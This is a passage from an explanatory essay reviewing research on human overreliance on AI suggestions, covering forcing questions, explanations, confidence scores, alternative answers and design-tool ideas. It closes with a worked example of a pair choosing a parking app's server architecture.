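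Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design based on user preference could easily pick the wrong one.

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication, and related experiments have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions when people looked for shortest paths through networks or corrected spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

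The experiment most relevant to software design used plans for writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five AI-generated plans with matching drafts. Three of the plans had a planted flaw: an inappropriate step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants judged whether the work was ready, then judged it again. Between the two judgments, three groups answered forcing questions and a control group only clicked to proceed. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed, and the third did both.

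Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing the mental effort people reported. Asking both questions didn't improve on this and may have been worse. Participants still thought the "what if" question was more helpful, which is another reason not to judge these designs by popularity.

A software designer could easily borrow the question about assumptions. The single count of free spaces relies on every student telling the app when they leave, and a pair that wrote this assumption down would probably doubt it. The count works when everything goes as intended, but software engineers may need such a prompt to consider other cases. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) found that engineers who used a coding agent mostly described this "happy path" and said little about anything else.

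People can also get past a forcing question without thinking. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novice programmers had to pass an "explanation gate" before applying AI-generated code. At first, 72% called it annoying or an obstacle. Later, 64% of those who fixed a bug in the code said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. But one participant, whose approach the researchers classed as "tautological", passed the gate and then failed to fix the bug. A designer could similarly write that a data model "stores the data the app needs" without learning anything about it.

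### Explanations and sources

An LLM can produce a plausible reason for a bad suggestion as easily as for a good one. It might correctly explain that a single count is simple and quick to read, without mentioning that the count will become inaccurate. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people usually form a general impression of the AI's competence instead of analysing each explanation. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression, and people then accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Their decisions improve if most of the answers are right, but they don't get better at telling which ones are wrong.

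Explanations can still help if they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For a data model, a useful explanation might name the requirement that each table serves, so that a designer can look it up in seconds. A long argument for the model's merits would be harder to check.

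Reading an explanation may also take more effort than people realise. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 novice computer science students evaluated Java code with and without an AI assistant. Their reaction times, a measure of mental workload, were 11.2% longer with the AI, but their own ratings of how demanding the work was didn't change. The study was small and included only novices, but it suggests that people's own ratings can miss some of the effort a remedy takes.

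Sources help people check facts, such as how many free requests a map service allows, but are less useful for judging whether a design suits the app, because no outside page describes that particular app. A source can also raise trust without anyone reading it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that clickable sources influence trust in AI, but this finding doesn't show that people use them to catch mistakes.

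### Confidence scores and second answers

A confidence score helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. One version of the meal experiment showed people the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and they did no better than with the explanation alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers across a range of questions. On questions about detecting deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Newer models' confidence scores may be more reliable, but developers of a design tool would need to check this before displaying them.

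Xu and colleagues also tested whether showing a second answer would help. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions included in the results, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the benefit came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 5.3 points when the AI was wrong, which could easily be due to chance. A second answer may still help in those cases. The AI was wrong on about 62% of all the questions, so if the smaller gain is real, it accounts for about a third of the overall improvement.

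People tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. The suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for instance by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis. On tedious tasks, people used them as a shortcut.

The participants were lay people answering questions with agreed answers, so professional designers might do better with two data models. But the order in which designers read them could still matter. Partners could reduce this effect by each reading a different one first.

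Xu and colleagues also tried having GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and pass people the parts where its confidence was low. This improved accuracy on some kinds of question but not on detecting deception, because the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A design review can fail in the same way if a pair checks every table in a data model separately without asking whether the app should store parking sessions.

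### Tools for design teams

At the end of the pair study, Jackson and colleagues propose three features for a shared design tool, none of which they built or tested. Designers could fork a conversation to explore different solutions in parallel, then merge the branches to compare them. The tool could warn partners when their separate conversations had diverged. It could also offer alternatives to counter anchoring.

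Forking seems most useful before the LLM has suggested anything. If partners fork after it has proposed a single count, both branches contain that proposal and may keep building on it. Merging the branches would also require more than combining their text, because later decisions in each branch depend on earlier ones. A tool that showed these dependencies would save the partners a lot of work.

A tool that warns partners when their conversations diverge would have to distinguish conflicts from useful differences. Partners who are deliberately exploring two architectures don't need alerts every few minutes and would probably learn to ignore them. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that people may discount an alternative just because it appears second.

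In the course study, Jackson and colleagues also suggest a chatbot that prompts students to follow the expert practices, perhaps by asking what they don't know or having them generate alternatives before choosing. This would remind students of the practices while they are making a decision, as cognitive forcing does, but it is also untested.

Some ideas for programming tools have gone one step further. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, first interviewed 17 developers in 2022 about their trust in AI coding tools. They then showed mock-ups of new features to 12 other developers as animated slides. The mock-ups covered three kinds of feature:

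- A dashboard showed how often the developer accepted suggestions, and compared this with the AI's confidence in different contexts.
- Quality indicators showed the AI's confidence in a whole suggestion, highlighted the parts it was least sure of, and rated its familiarity with the file.
- Controls let developers say what kind of help they wanted, restrict suggestions to those that had passed a security check, and choose which files the AI used as context.

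The developers mostly liked these ideas, and one said they would look more closely at the highlighted parts of a suggestion. But another, P6, warned that people might accept a suggestion without thinking because of a high score, or reject a valid one because of low familiarity. Developers also worried that the statistics would be hard to interpret, that employers could use them for surveillance, and that adjusting the controls would take too much time.

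Wang and colleagues overstate their findings when they say in their discussion that the dashboard "proved to be effective" in helping developers form accurate expectations. Nobody used the dashboard on real work, and they say elsewhere that they weren't trying to measure how well any design worked.

Highlighting would also miss omissions in a software design, such as a data model with no table for parking sessions, because it can mark only doubtful classes or relationships that are already there. The security control is more promising because it relies on a separate check instead of the AI's self-assessment, though a similar check for data models could cover only rules that software can test.

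### One architecture choice, step by step

Pair 6 had to choose between a single server program and a serverless system. If a pair faced the same choice today, a model would probably recommend one of the two. The pair could combine several of these remedies, although nobody has tested the combination. Ghosh and colleagues' results are a reason to use only one forcing question.

Before opening the chat, each partner spends five minutes writing down a tentative answer and the criteria for choosing. Novices may not have an answer, but they can still list criteria. For example, one might write that the app must cope with the morning rush, and the other that somebody has to maintain it after launch.

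The partners then start separate conversations with the LLM, using the same requirements. Each partner asks for three architectures, the requirements each one serves and its main drawback, without a recommendation. If the lists differ, the pair has more options to compare, but there may be other options even if the lists match.

Next, they ask for a recommendation. Suppose the LLM recommends a serverless system because it can handle sudden increases in traffic. The partners ask themselves what this assumes, and realise that it assumes the morning rush would overwhelm a single server.

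The pair can check the LLM's reason with a rough calculation. If 5,000 students each send the server four requests a day, it receives 20,000 requests daily. If half of them arrive within one hour, the server receives about three a second (10,000 ÷ 3,600). An ordinary server can handle far more than that, so the LLM's reason is poor even if the pair's estimate is ten times too low.

The recommendation could still be a good choice even though the reason given for it was bad, so the partners go back to their criteria and ask who would maintain the system. If the university has nobody to keep a server running and up to date, a serverless system may be better, because the cloud company does most of that work. If the university already runs similar servers, the single program is probably simpler.

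The partners record their choice, the reason for it and what would make them reconsider, such as the university hiring someone to run its servers. They paste this record into both LLM conversations before asking for anything else, because otherwise the LLM may give one partner APIs for the architecture they rejected.
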